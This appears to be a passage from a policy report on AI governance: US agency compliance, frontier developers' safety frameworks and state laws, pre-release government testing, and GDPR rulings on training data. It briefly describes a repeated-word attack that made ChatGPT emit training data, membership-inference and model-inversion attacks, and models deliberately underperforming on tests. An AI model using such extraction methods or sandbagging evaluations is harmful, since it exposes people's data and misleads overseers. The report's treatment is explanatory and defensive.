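The new memo also left out NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide. Lee and colleagues point out that the 2024 version encouraged agencies to add practices from the framework, while the 2025 version encourages them to develop their own. Yet in July 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services announced an audit of the department's AI governance, and HHS OIG's *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the framework among the federal requirements the audit is based on. A department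 team that had dropped the framework because OMB no longer mentioned it would have to justify that decision to an auditor.

### What agencies did after the deadline

Compliance was uneven long before April 2026. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions required by earlier federal AI rules and found that nearly half of agencies had failed to publish inventories. After compliance plans under the new memo came due in September 2025, FedScoop could find only about 20.

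FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done by the 3 April deadline for managing AI risks (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Labor had one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information, and said it had paused or ended anything that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed systems and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The deadline seems to have worked roughly as intended at these two departments.

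The Department of Energy decided that two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistants were no longer high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Those changes may well be right, since an office assistant seldom makes decisions about people. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither posted an update nor answered the reporters. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents identify people by photographing them. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution didn't accept that as an excuse.

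Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 AI uses in the 2025 inventories of 41 agencies, up 69 percent in a year. High-impact uses rose from 351 to 445 but fell from 16.5 to 12.3 percent of the total. That fall alone proves little, because NASA added some 400 entries, mostly research. Comparing the same systems across both years is more informative. Of those that Brookings could match, 175 kept their high-impact designation and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. One of the downgraded systems triages threats at FBI field offices. In more than half the cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

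This evidence indicates that the change of wording removed some sensitive systems from the rules, but far fewer than it could have. Most officials kept the label even when the new definition allowed them to drop it, perhaps because their assessments were already under way.

FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported that the 2025 inventory lists another 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but determined not to be. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, called the principal-basis test extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, argued that it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis.

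Waivers are very rare, although OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report them. FedScoop found one in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Energy Department doesn't classify as high-impact. Waivers are probably rare because they take more work than exemptions. To waive a practice, a chief AI officer has to write a risk assessment of the particular system, recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, whereas an official who decides that a system is not high-impact has to write to the chief AI officer. The number of waivers is therefore a poor measure of how often agencies avoid the practices, and the exemptions in the inventories are more informative.

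More than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risk controls, according to Brookings. Agencies compile the inventories themselves, and most had published theirs by the April deadline, so a blank field may mean that an agency hadn't tested a system or only that nobody had filled in the form. An audit can establish which. In May 2026 the Department of Agriculture's inspector general attributed the gaps it found to the department putting AI adoption ahead of the controls in federal guidance, which could leave its systems open to data breaches (USDA OIG, 2026). The department had a chief AI officer but had not updated its policies or put the minimum practices in place for its riskiest systems, according to a summary of the findings in Government Executive (2026). Of 82 AI uses, 73 had no authorization to operate, the security approval that federal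 systems need before they go live, according to ExecutiveGov. That requirement is older than any of the AI memos.

Auditors also found that inventories can be late or incomplete. FedScoop, citing the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported that the Small Business Administration did not publish its first inventory until March 2026. GAO also found that the tax service's inventory omitted several AI tools that officials said they had contracted for to help build criminal cases. Missing entries matter more than blank fields because every later step, from testing to appeals, starts from the inventory.

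Officials at these agencies had kept the parts of the system that cost little to keep. Having a chief AI officer takes one appointment, but testing 90 medical systems takes skilled staff, and many of the specialists the government hired in 2024 were easy to dismiss in the cuts of early 2025. Brookings couldn't establish how many had left. A private company with a similar budget problem would probably make the same choice, so the number of filled posts is a poor measure of whether oversight works.

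### Frontier developers: from promises to statutes

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden White House that they would test new models before release, using both their own staff and outside experts. They also promised to protect their models from theft and share information about risks. The companies meant the promises to last until regulation covered the same issues, and they faced no penalty for breaking them. Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not affect the promises.

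Companies then began to write safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Under a typical entry, if tests show that a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the company must strengthen its security against theft and its safeguards against misuse before it releases the model.

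At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries agreed to publish frameworks of this kind. They would set thresholds for intolerable risk and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. This was the industry's strongest collective version of the promise, but it was voluntary.

The EU was the first to tie safety frameworks to binding law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and the code of practice of July 2025 explains one way to do so. Developers that sign its safety chapter must write a framework, follow it, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model. They must always consider four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.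 Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the act's requirements and find its own way to show that it does.

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to hire outside auditors every year. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has neither requirement. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must also describe how they use outside evaluators and how they govern the process internally. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Breaking the law, or making a materially false statement about compliance, carries a fine of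 up to $1 million per violation.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar provision, which barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, legislators had agreed to remove that ban and replace much of the text with provisions close to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

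Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028, a duty that California had dropped. Morrison Foerster noted when the law passed that it was the first such requirement in any state. Developers have time to prepare before the audits begin, but Congress could also override the law in that time.

These laws preserved what companies were already doing, which probably helps explain why SB 53 is still in force. A developer with a published framework had little new to build and so had little reason to fight the law. Preserving existing practice also makes the law's strength depend on the framework, which the developer writes.

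### Developers that weakened their frameworks

Several developers have used that freedom. In February 2025 Google DeepMind added a statement to its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. In an April revision of its own framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached conditions, including publicly acknowledging the adjustment and checking that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The same revision removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities OpenAI tracked, and the company said it would handle that risk through its usage rules instead.

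Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, shortly before first having to apply it, to exclude some attacks by sophisticated insiders. Its original policy had also committed it to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with a model's abilities. A larger change in February 2026 separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved many of the stricter measures into the second group.

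Google DeepMind and OpenAI tied their new conditions to what competitors do, and Anthropic gave competition as one reason for its 2026 revision. The argument is that if one careful company stops while others continue, the public faces the same danger and the careful company loses its influence over how the technology develops. Anthropic added that governments had been slower to act than it expected in 2023, and that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. The argument about competition has some force, because a commitment that a company will abandon under pressure doesn't protect anyone, and it may be better to admit this in advance. But every company can cite the others to justify loosening its policy, and the companies with the most cautious policies have the most room to do so. The Seoul commitment did not include an exception for what competitors do.

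Anthropic's revision came less than two months after California's SB 53 took effect. The law requires a company to explain such a change but does not require it to keep the stricter version. The revision weakened Anthropic's commitments but added regular public reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

A framework with legal force also has to be clear enough to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong cyber abilities. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only when such a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. Whoever was right, the dispute gives developers' lawyers a reason to prefer vague commitments, because an outsider can prove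 that a company broke a specific one such as "we will not release above this score".

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in April, yet in July it signed the EU code, which requires signatories to assess manipulation. A team that had thrown away its persuasion tests in the spring would have needed similar ones by the summer. Storing the test tasks and past results would have cost almost nothing, so a developer that drops a risk category has good reason to archive them.

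### Government access to unreleased models

The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntary, covered only those two companies and included no commitment to publish the results. The federal requirement to report safety tests ended five months later, when Order 14110 was revoked.

Order 14409 brought back a general route for government access to AI models in June 2026 and put different agencies in charge. Under the text in the Federal Register, officials first develop a classified process for measuring a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for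 up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, that receive the model next.

The 30 days therefore end before the partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. Problems could still come to light while only the partners have access, depending on how long that lasts. The order gives the government no power to delay a release, and it doesn't specify what happens if testers find something alarming near the end of the 30 days.

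The tests are narrower than those developers run under their own frameworks. The order counts only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, meaning protection against threats like cyberattacks. The government's review therefore doesn't replace a developer's own work on the other risks.

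Keeping the test questions secret prevents developers from training a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on them. But it also prevents developers from repeating the test after fixing a problem. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so how useful the results are will depend on how officials apply that phrase.

Little is public about the framework that officials completed in August, and outsiders don't know where the threshold lies or how many companies take part. The Congressional Research Service raised other problems in its July analysis of the order. The order came with no new money, and it was unclear which organizations had the resources and expertise to build the benchmarks. Companies that take part may face probing questions about a model's architecture and training data. The government will also hold a concentrated store of sensitive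 details about models and their weaknesses, which could attract attackers.

Order 14409 requires protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against leaks and theft by insiders. A developer that wants to take part can prepare for most of this without seeing the framework. It needs an isolated environment where outsiders can test a model but not copy it, logs of what the testers do, and a person with authority to decide what they may see. The same arrangement would work for an auditor in Illinois or an external evaluator under the EU code. Only the security clearances and the NSA's procedures are specific to the order.

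### The September accord

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is the latest voluntary promise. It has four layers: controls on the models, internal checks, outside checks and an independent board committee. Banks have overseen their models in much the same way since 2011, but bank examiners can inspect the work and demand changes, and nobody has that power under the accord.

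The six signatories differ from those of earlier agreements. Meta signed, though it had refused the EU code, and so did Nvidia, which is better known for the chips that other developers use. Amazon and Microsoft, which joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign. Because each agreement has its own signatories and wording, a company's obligations can change considerably from one to the next without anyone announcing a retreat.

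On paper, the accord goes further than any US statute now in force. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its internal governance and its use of outside evaluators, but not to have a separate checking team, an auditor or a board committee. The accord's practical effect depends on details that the four layers leave open. An auditor that the company selects, pays and can replace may hesitate to report that a release should have waited. A board committee can act on a warning only if it hears about it before the release. An auditor or committee in that position would not provide what the bank regulators called "effective challenge".

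A signatory that ignored the accord might still face legal action. State attorneys general already accuse OpenAI of deceiving customers about safety, and a company that advertised an audit it never commissioned would risk a similar claim. Such claims are weak enforcement because they cover only what the company has told the public and come after the fact. Until Illinois's audits begin in 2028, a developer that quietly lets its outside audit lapse will probably break no US law on frontier models.

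## Data controls under changing readings of the GDPR

The text of the GDPR has barely changed since 2018, unlike US rules on agency testing and developers' frameworks, which officials rewrote. Companies have still had to rework their GDPR controls because courts and regulators have changed how they interpret the law. For AI, most of these changes concern sending personal data to the US, training models on it, and deciding what counts as personal data.

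The GDPR defines personal data as any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. The organization that decides why and how to use the data is the controller. It needs a legal basis for each use, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests do not override. National authorities enforce the law and together form the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which publishes shared interpretations of it.

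### Sending data to the US

The GDPR restricts exports of personal data so that companies can't escape the law by processing the data abroad. The European Commission can decide that a country protects data adequately, and data may then flow there freely. Without such a decision, the sender and the recipient can sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises to protect the data to EU standards.

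The Commission's decisions for the US have covered only companies that join a certification scheme. These companies publicly promise to follow a list of privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any that break the promise. The first scheme, Safe Harbor, dated from 2000. The Court of Justice struck it down in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020, both times because of US surveillance (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). The current scheme, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. Companies waited about nine months for the second scheme and three years for the third, so they had no valid scheme for about a third of the time between October 2015 and December 2026.

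The EU Court of Justice upheld the standard contractual clauses in its 2020 Schrems II ruling. Because a contract doesn't bind the recipient's government, the Court told senders to check whether the law of the destination country lets the recipient keep its promises, to add safeguards if it doesn't, and to stop sending data if no safeguard is enough. In 2021 the EDPB turned this into a procedure in which a company lists its transfers, identifies the legal tool behind each one, assesses the foreign law, chooses extra measures and repeats the check periodically. The EDPB accepted encryption for data that a US supplier only stores, provided the keys stay in Europe. It could not identify an effective technical measure for cases where the supplier has to read the data, because a government can order the supplier to hand over whatever it can read. Most companies that send prompts to a language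 model hosted in the US are in this position, since the model normally works on readable text.

Suppose a European retailer sent personal data to forty US suppliers in July 2020 and relied only on their Privacy Shield certifications. On the day of the Schrems II ruling, it lost its legal ground for all forty transfers. Before it could replace that ground, it had to find out which teams were sending what data to which suppliers. It then had to negotiate contract clauses with suppliers whose other European customers were all asking for the same thing.

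The second retailer already had clauses in its contracts and encrypted its backups with keys it held itself. It also had a data map, which recorded what personal data it held, where the data came from and where it went. It still had to assess US law, which the Court had not previously required, but it could start with the riskiest suppliers. Its backups needed no change. For suppliers that had to read the data, it could move the work to Europe, remove customers' names, or accept a legal risk that it could at least describe to its board.

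Even this retailer had to update its existing contracts, because the European Commission replaced the standard contractual clauses in June 2021 and gave companies until December 2022 to switch. The promise to protect the data was the core of that control, and the old wording was the layer tied to specific rules.

Clauses can also be ruled inadequate. Meta relied on them, with added safeguards, to transfer Facebook users' data to the US after Privacy Shield was invalidated. In May 2023 Ireland's data protection authority decided that the clauses and safeguards did not make up for the weaknesses of US law, fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend the transfers. The new framework took effect two months later, before the suspension did.

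A data map can fail as well if nobody checks it against the servers. In 2025 the Irish authority fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because staff in China could access European users' data without adequate checks on how Chinese law would affect it. TikTok had told the authority that it did not store this data in China, but later admitted finding some there. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), Ireland accounted for €531 million of the €1.15 billion in GDPR fines across Europe that year, and this case made up almost all of Ireland's total.

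### Where the 2023 framework stands

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework. The court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, it held that US agencies may collect data in bulk without prior authorization if a court can review the collection afterwards, and that the US Data Protection Review Court provides such review. The court also reasoned that US protection must be substantially equivalent to the EU's but need not be identical, according to Clifford Chance's *Transatlantic data transfers* (2025). Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, asking the Court of Justice of the EU to either annul the framework or send the case back, according to that court's notice of the appeal.

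The Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026, and *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) counted more than 3,700 participating organizations on that date. In June the US Supreme Court had held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. This is a problem for the framework because EU treaty law requires independent oversight of data protection, and the Commission's decision on the framework refers to the FTC 259 times, according to *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by Max Schrems's campaign group noyb. The EDPB asked the Commission in July to review the framework. In August Schrems, whose cases brought down the first two schemes, said that his lawyers were drafting a third challenge.

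Officials on both sides told a conference in November that the framework was safe. Alex Greenstein, the US official responsible for it, saw no practical effect from the US judgment because the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission added that the judgment does not affect the other transfer tools, including the clauses.

Klingvall's point about the clauses holds for the FTC but less well for surveillance. The Data Protection Review Court is part of the US Justice Department, and its independence depends on President Biden's executive order, which President Trump could change. A company that uses clauses also depends on that order, because it counts the review court as a protection when it assesses US law. If Trump revoked the order, both the certification and the clauses would weaken. Encryption with European keys would keep working, which is a good reason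 to use it for sensitive data that a supplier only has to store.

### ChatGPT in Italy

The second change concerns training. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the Garante conditionally lifted the ban in April, and that within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and introduced age checks.

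In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had not identified a legal basis before training its models, had told people too little, had no system for checking ages, and had not reported the March 2023 fault to the Garante. OpenAI also had to run a six-month campaign on Italian television, radio, newspapers and the internet. Mondaq's *Data privacy violation* notes that the campaign was to tell people how to object to the use of their data for training.

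On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the Garante's decision to fine OpenAI because the wrong authority had made it. A company with a single base in the EU answers mainly to that country's authority. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. The Irish authority recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the Garante decided the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date, but the judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless another authority has already made its final decision.

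The judge did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that it can, because OpenAI had no Irish base when it launched ChatGPT. If that is right, nobody may be able to punish conduct from that period. This gap would not protect a developer's current conduct, which a regulator in the country where it is based can still act on.

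The campaign was the only measure OpenAI built or had to build for the Garante that lost its legal basis, because it rested solely on the annulled decision. The privacy notice and the opt-out serve duties that apply throughout the EU, whichever authority enforces them. A company that had removed both after the judgment would have had to justify the removal to the Irish authority.

Elsewhere, regulators changed how companies trained their models without imposing fines. Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public posts in June 2024 after the Irish authority intervened. It resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, de-identified training data, and output filters. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, these conditions had little in common with Meta's original plan. X went further and agreed to stop using its EU users' public posts to train Grok after the Irish authority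 took it to court.

### When a model counts as anonymous

Meta's pause led the Irish authority to ask the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data itself contains personal data. Models memorize some of their training text, even though their weights are numbers in which nobody can look up a name. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually produced passages from its training data, including people's contact details.

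The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted in December 2024, rejects the claim that every trained model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set from the model itself is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both tests take into account all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

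The first test mainly concerns people who can get the model's weights, and the second mainly concerns people who can only type questions. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* mentions two relevant attacks. In membership inference, an attacker checks whether the model predicts a record unusually well, which suggests that the record was in the training data. In model inversion, the attacker uses the model's responses to reconstruct what it learned about a person. An output filter can help against typed questions but not against an attacker who has the weights.

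Authorities assess a claim of anonymity from the developer's documents, so the developer needs evidence from each stage of the work:

- **Collection:** which sources it used, which it excluded, and how it removed names, addresses and duplicates. Duplicates matter because models memorize repeated text more readily.
- **Training:** any method that limits how much the model can learn from one person's data, and the settings used.
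- **Testing:** which attacks it tried, who ran them, the results, and what it changed afterwards.
- **Release:** filters, limits on access, and the instructions it gives to companies that deploy the model.

To test for memorization, a developer might take 10,000 training records that contain contact details and 10,000 similar records that were not used in training. The developer gives the model the first half of each record and counts how often it completes the rest correctly. If it does so for 30 of the training records and two of the others, memorization probably explains about 28 of the correct completions, or 0.28 percent of the training records. The EDPB sets no figure for "insignificant", so the developer has to choose a limit, justify it in writing, and run the test again when someone publishes a better attack.

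A model that passes both tests falls outside the GDPR as long as operating it involves no personal data. The EDPB considers that unlawful training should not affect the later use of such a model. If the model still contains personal data, authorities decide case by case how unlawful training affects what the developer does with it. A company that deploys such a model from another developer has to make an appropriate check that it was not trained unlawfully, including where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. The Rome judgment shows the limits of the second check, because a deployer cannot learn from an annulled fine whether the training was lawful.

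The EDPB also accepted that developers can rely on legitimate interest if they pass a three-step test. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The developer must need the data and have no less intrusive way to reach the same goal. And the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the interest, which depends partly on whether they could reasonably expect this use of their data. A developer can improve its position with extra safeguards, but measures that the law already requires don't count. An opt-out therefore adds little unless it goes beyond the GDPR's right to object, for example by working before training starts and not asking for reasons.

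The opinion is guidance, and A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* lists sensitive data, automated decisions and impact assessments among the topics the opinion excludes. The EDPB could also revise its tests. A developer would then have to reorganize its file, but the extraction results would still show whether the model reveals personal data.

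### When coded data counts as personal

Pseudonymisation means replacing names and other identifiers with codes and keeping the key separately. The controller that holds the key can still identify everyone, so the data remains personal for that controller. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether it is also personal for a recipient without the key.

The Court of Justice addressed this question on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, agreed with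 them.

The Court held that coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether each can reasonably identify the people in it. But the Board's duty to inform people depended on its own position when it collected the comments. It could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them about Deloitte even if the comments were not personal data in Deloitte's hands. The case arose under a separate law for EU institutions, but that law defines personal data as the GDPR does.

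Suppose a hospital sends coded scans and doctors' notes to a company that trains diagnostic software. The hospital must follow the GDPR in full and tell patients who receives the data. If the company cannot reasonably identify any patient, the data might not count as personal data in its hands. Lacking the key to the codes is not enough to show this, so the company would also want a contract that forbids re-identification, records of who has access, and a test in which someone tries to identify patients from the notes. The test matters because a rare illness and a small town can be enough to identify a patient.

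Whether the data counts as personal can change without any new ruling. The company might buy a second dataset that lets it match patients, or merge with a business that holds the key. A better language model might connect notes that no person would have connected. If the company had already dropped its access limits and deletion schedule, it would then hold personal data without the controls to protect it. The ruling therefore made pseudonymisation more valuable, but it also made removing the controls around it risky.

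### The proposed amendments

Lawmakers have been trying to settle the same question in the text of the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. One part became the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, which also gave companies more room to use sensitive data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. The part that would amend the GDPR has moved more slowly.

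The Commission wanted to add three sentences to the definition of personal data, according to Millendorf's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*. Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) describes the result as a "relative" concept, under which information is personal only for a holder who can identify the person. The Commission also proposed to give itself a power to adopt detailed rules on pseudonymisation. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026) reported that a draft by the member states, dated 20 February 2026, dropped the new definition. The draft also dropped the pseudonymisation power, and the digital rights network EDRi welcomed its removal in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In written comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), France praised the draft for keeping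 the current definition as the Court's latest case law interprets it.

The governments then disagreed for months. They put off a vote planned for 29 June, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026), and agreed a position only on 21 October. That position keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation, The Brussels Times reports in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations on the final text come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The original definition is therefore still in force in early December 2026, and *EDPS v SRB* governs how to interpret it. A company that stopped protecting coded data in November 2025 because it expected the new definition would have been wrong within three months.

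The Commission's proposal would also state in the law that companies can rely on legitimate interest to train and develop AI. In return, they would have to minimize the data, prevent the model from disclosing what it retains, and give people an unconditional right to object. The EDPB already counts most of these measures in a developer's favour, so a developer that follows its opinion would have little to add. However, the developer's opt-out would become a legal duty and no longer count as an extra safeguard.

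Critics attack the governments' position from opposite sides. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, says it often weakens data protection to make data easier to use, and noyb, in *AI*, sees massive loopholes for AI companies. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the member states' draft left too much to the regulators whose strict interpretations had prompted the reform. Both complaints may be fair, since a vague permission can be read generously or strictly.

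### Eight controls after three changes

| Control | Required in December 2026? | Evidence that a company uses it | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data map | Yes; most controllers must keep records of processing | Transfer reviews and deletions that relied on it | Indirect: staff can protect only the data they can find |
| Minimisation | Yes, for all personal data | Sources and fields dropped before training | Strong: nobody can leak data the company never had |
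| Encryption | Where the risk justifies it | Logs of who holds and uses the keys | Strong for stored data, weak while a system reads it |
| Contractual clauses | For many transfers without an adequacy decision | Signed contracts and dated assessments of foreign law | Limited: they do not bind governments |
| Consent banners | For most tracking; the amendments would reduce them | Trackers that stay off after a refusal | Weak if people click without reading |
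| Opt-outs | Where the legal basis is legitimate interest | Objections applied before a training run | Helps only people who know about it |
| Output filters | Not by name; they support a claim of anonymity | Attack tests with the filter on and off | Partial: the data stays in the model |
| Deletion | On valid request, or when the purpose ends | Logs that cover backups and copies | Strong in databases, weak in trained models |

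The data map survived all three changes best because each began with a question about where data was. It also helps a company identify whose data leaked in time to meet the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach. If a developer loses a case, under the EDPB's opinion an authority can order it to erase the part of a dataset it used unlawfully or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset or even the model. A map that traces every source gives the developer a better chance of losing only one of them.

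Deletion is less effective in AI than in ordinary software because removing a record from the training data doesn't remove it from a model that has already learned it. Retraining a large model for one person is rarely practical. A developer can instead keep a list of deleted records, leave them out of the next training run, and filter them from the model's outputs in the meantime. The filter is only temporary protection, as the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT showed, so developers should test for data extraction with the filter off as well as on.

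Consent banners have the worst record. In 2020 Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that only 12 percent of the banners on 680 popular British websites met minimal requirements based on European law. In an experiment, removing the refuse button from the first screen raised consent by more than 20 percentage points, so a high consent rate may reflect the layout more than what people want. If lawmakers cut back the banners, companies will discard the pop-ups, but the code that blocks trackers after someone refuses will still be useful because it can respond to a browser setting instead.

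### The cost of extra layers

A finance director could object that most of this guards against events that may never happen. The framework has survived its first court challenge, and thousands of organizations rely on it. Enforcement is also patchy. PPC Land cites EDPB figures showing only 1.3 percent of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. noyb says large firms had paid just 0.6 percent of the fines the Irish authority imposed on them, with billions under appeal. Days before the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon.

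Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, has argued that the GDPR adds about 20 percent to European firms' data costs compared with US firms. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the promised saving from the whole Digital Omnibus package at €5 billion by 2029. Neither figure measures the cost of backup safeguards, but both suggest that companies have reason to watch what they spend on compliance.

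The objection is strongest against spending meant only to avoid fines. An order to stop can cost a company more than a fine and takes effect sooner. No fine was needed for the Garante's ban to take ChatGPT off the Italian market within days, for Meta to lose almost a year of training on European posts, or for X to give up that data altogether.

Whether to prepare for the loss of the framework depends partly on expected cost. Suppose that mapping transfers and adding clauses costs €50,000 now, but would cost €200,000, including interrupted services, if done in a hurry after a ruling against the framework. Preparing early then saves money on average if the chance of such a ruling is above one in four. Safe Harbor lasted fifteen years and Privacy Shield four, which is too short a record for a precise estimate, but with one appeal pending and another challenge in preparation, one in four seems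 plausible.

Some layers are also more of a burden than others. Many US suppliers already include the clauses in their standard contracts as a fallback, so adding them takes little work. The company will use the data map whatever the Court decides. Encryption with the company's own keys prevents the supplier from searching or analysing the data, so it makes sense mainly for sensitive records that the supplier only stores. If the framework survives, a prepared company will mainly have wasted the work of writing its assessments of US surveillance law. It can keep those short for low-risk transfers and write fuller ones for data such as medical records.

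## Controls tied to a number, a label or a government filing

Some controls are tied much more closely to the details of one rule than a data map or an encryption key is. A developer may run extra tests only because a model's training exceeded a threshold in a statute. It may label its images in the format one country requires, or collect security records to answer one office's questions. Between 2023 and 2026, lawmakers changed or dropped all three kinds of rule.

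### How developers count training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to train a model. Legal duties apply above a set amount, called a compute threshold. Lawmakers use this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe two ways to make the estimate. One starts from the hardware:

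C = N × L × H × U

The number of operations used to train a model is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they run, H is the most operations each chip can perform per second, and U is the share of that maximum they achieve on average. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) on 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second and averages half of that. Then C = 20,000 × 7,776,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5, or about 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

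The other method estimates C from the size of the model and its training text. For most large language models, C is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 640 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens gives the same 7.7 × 10²⁵.

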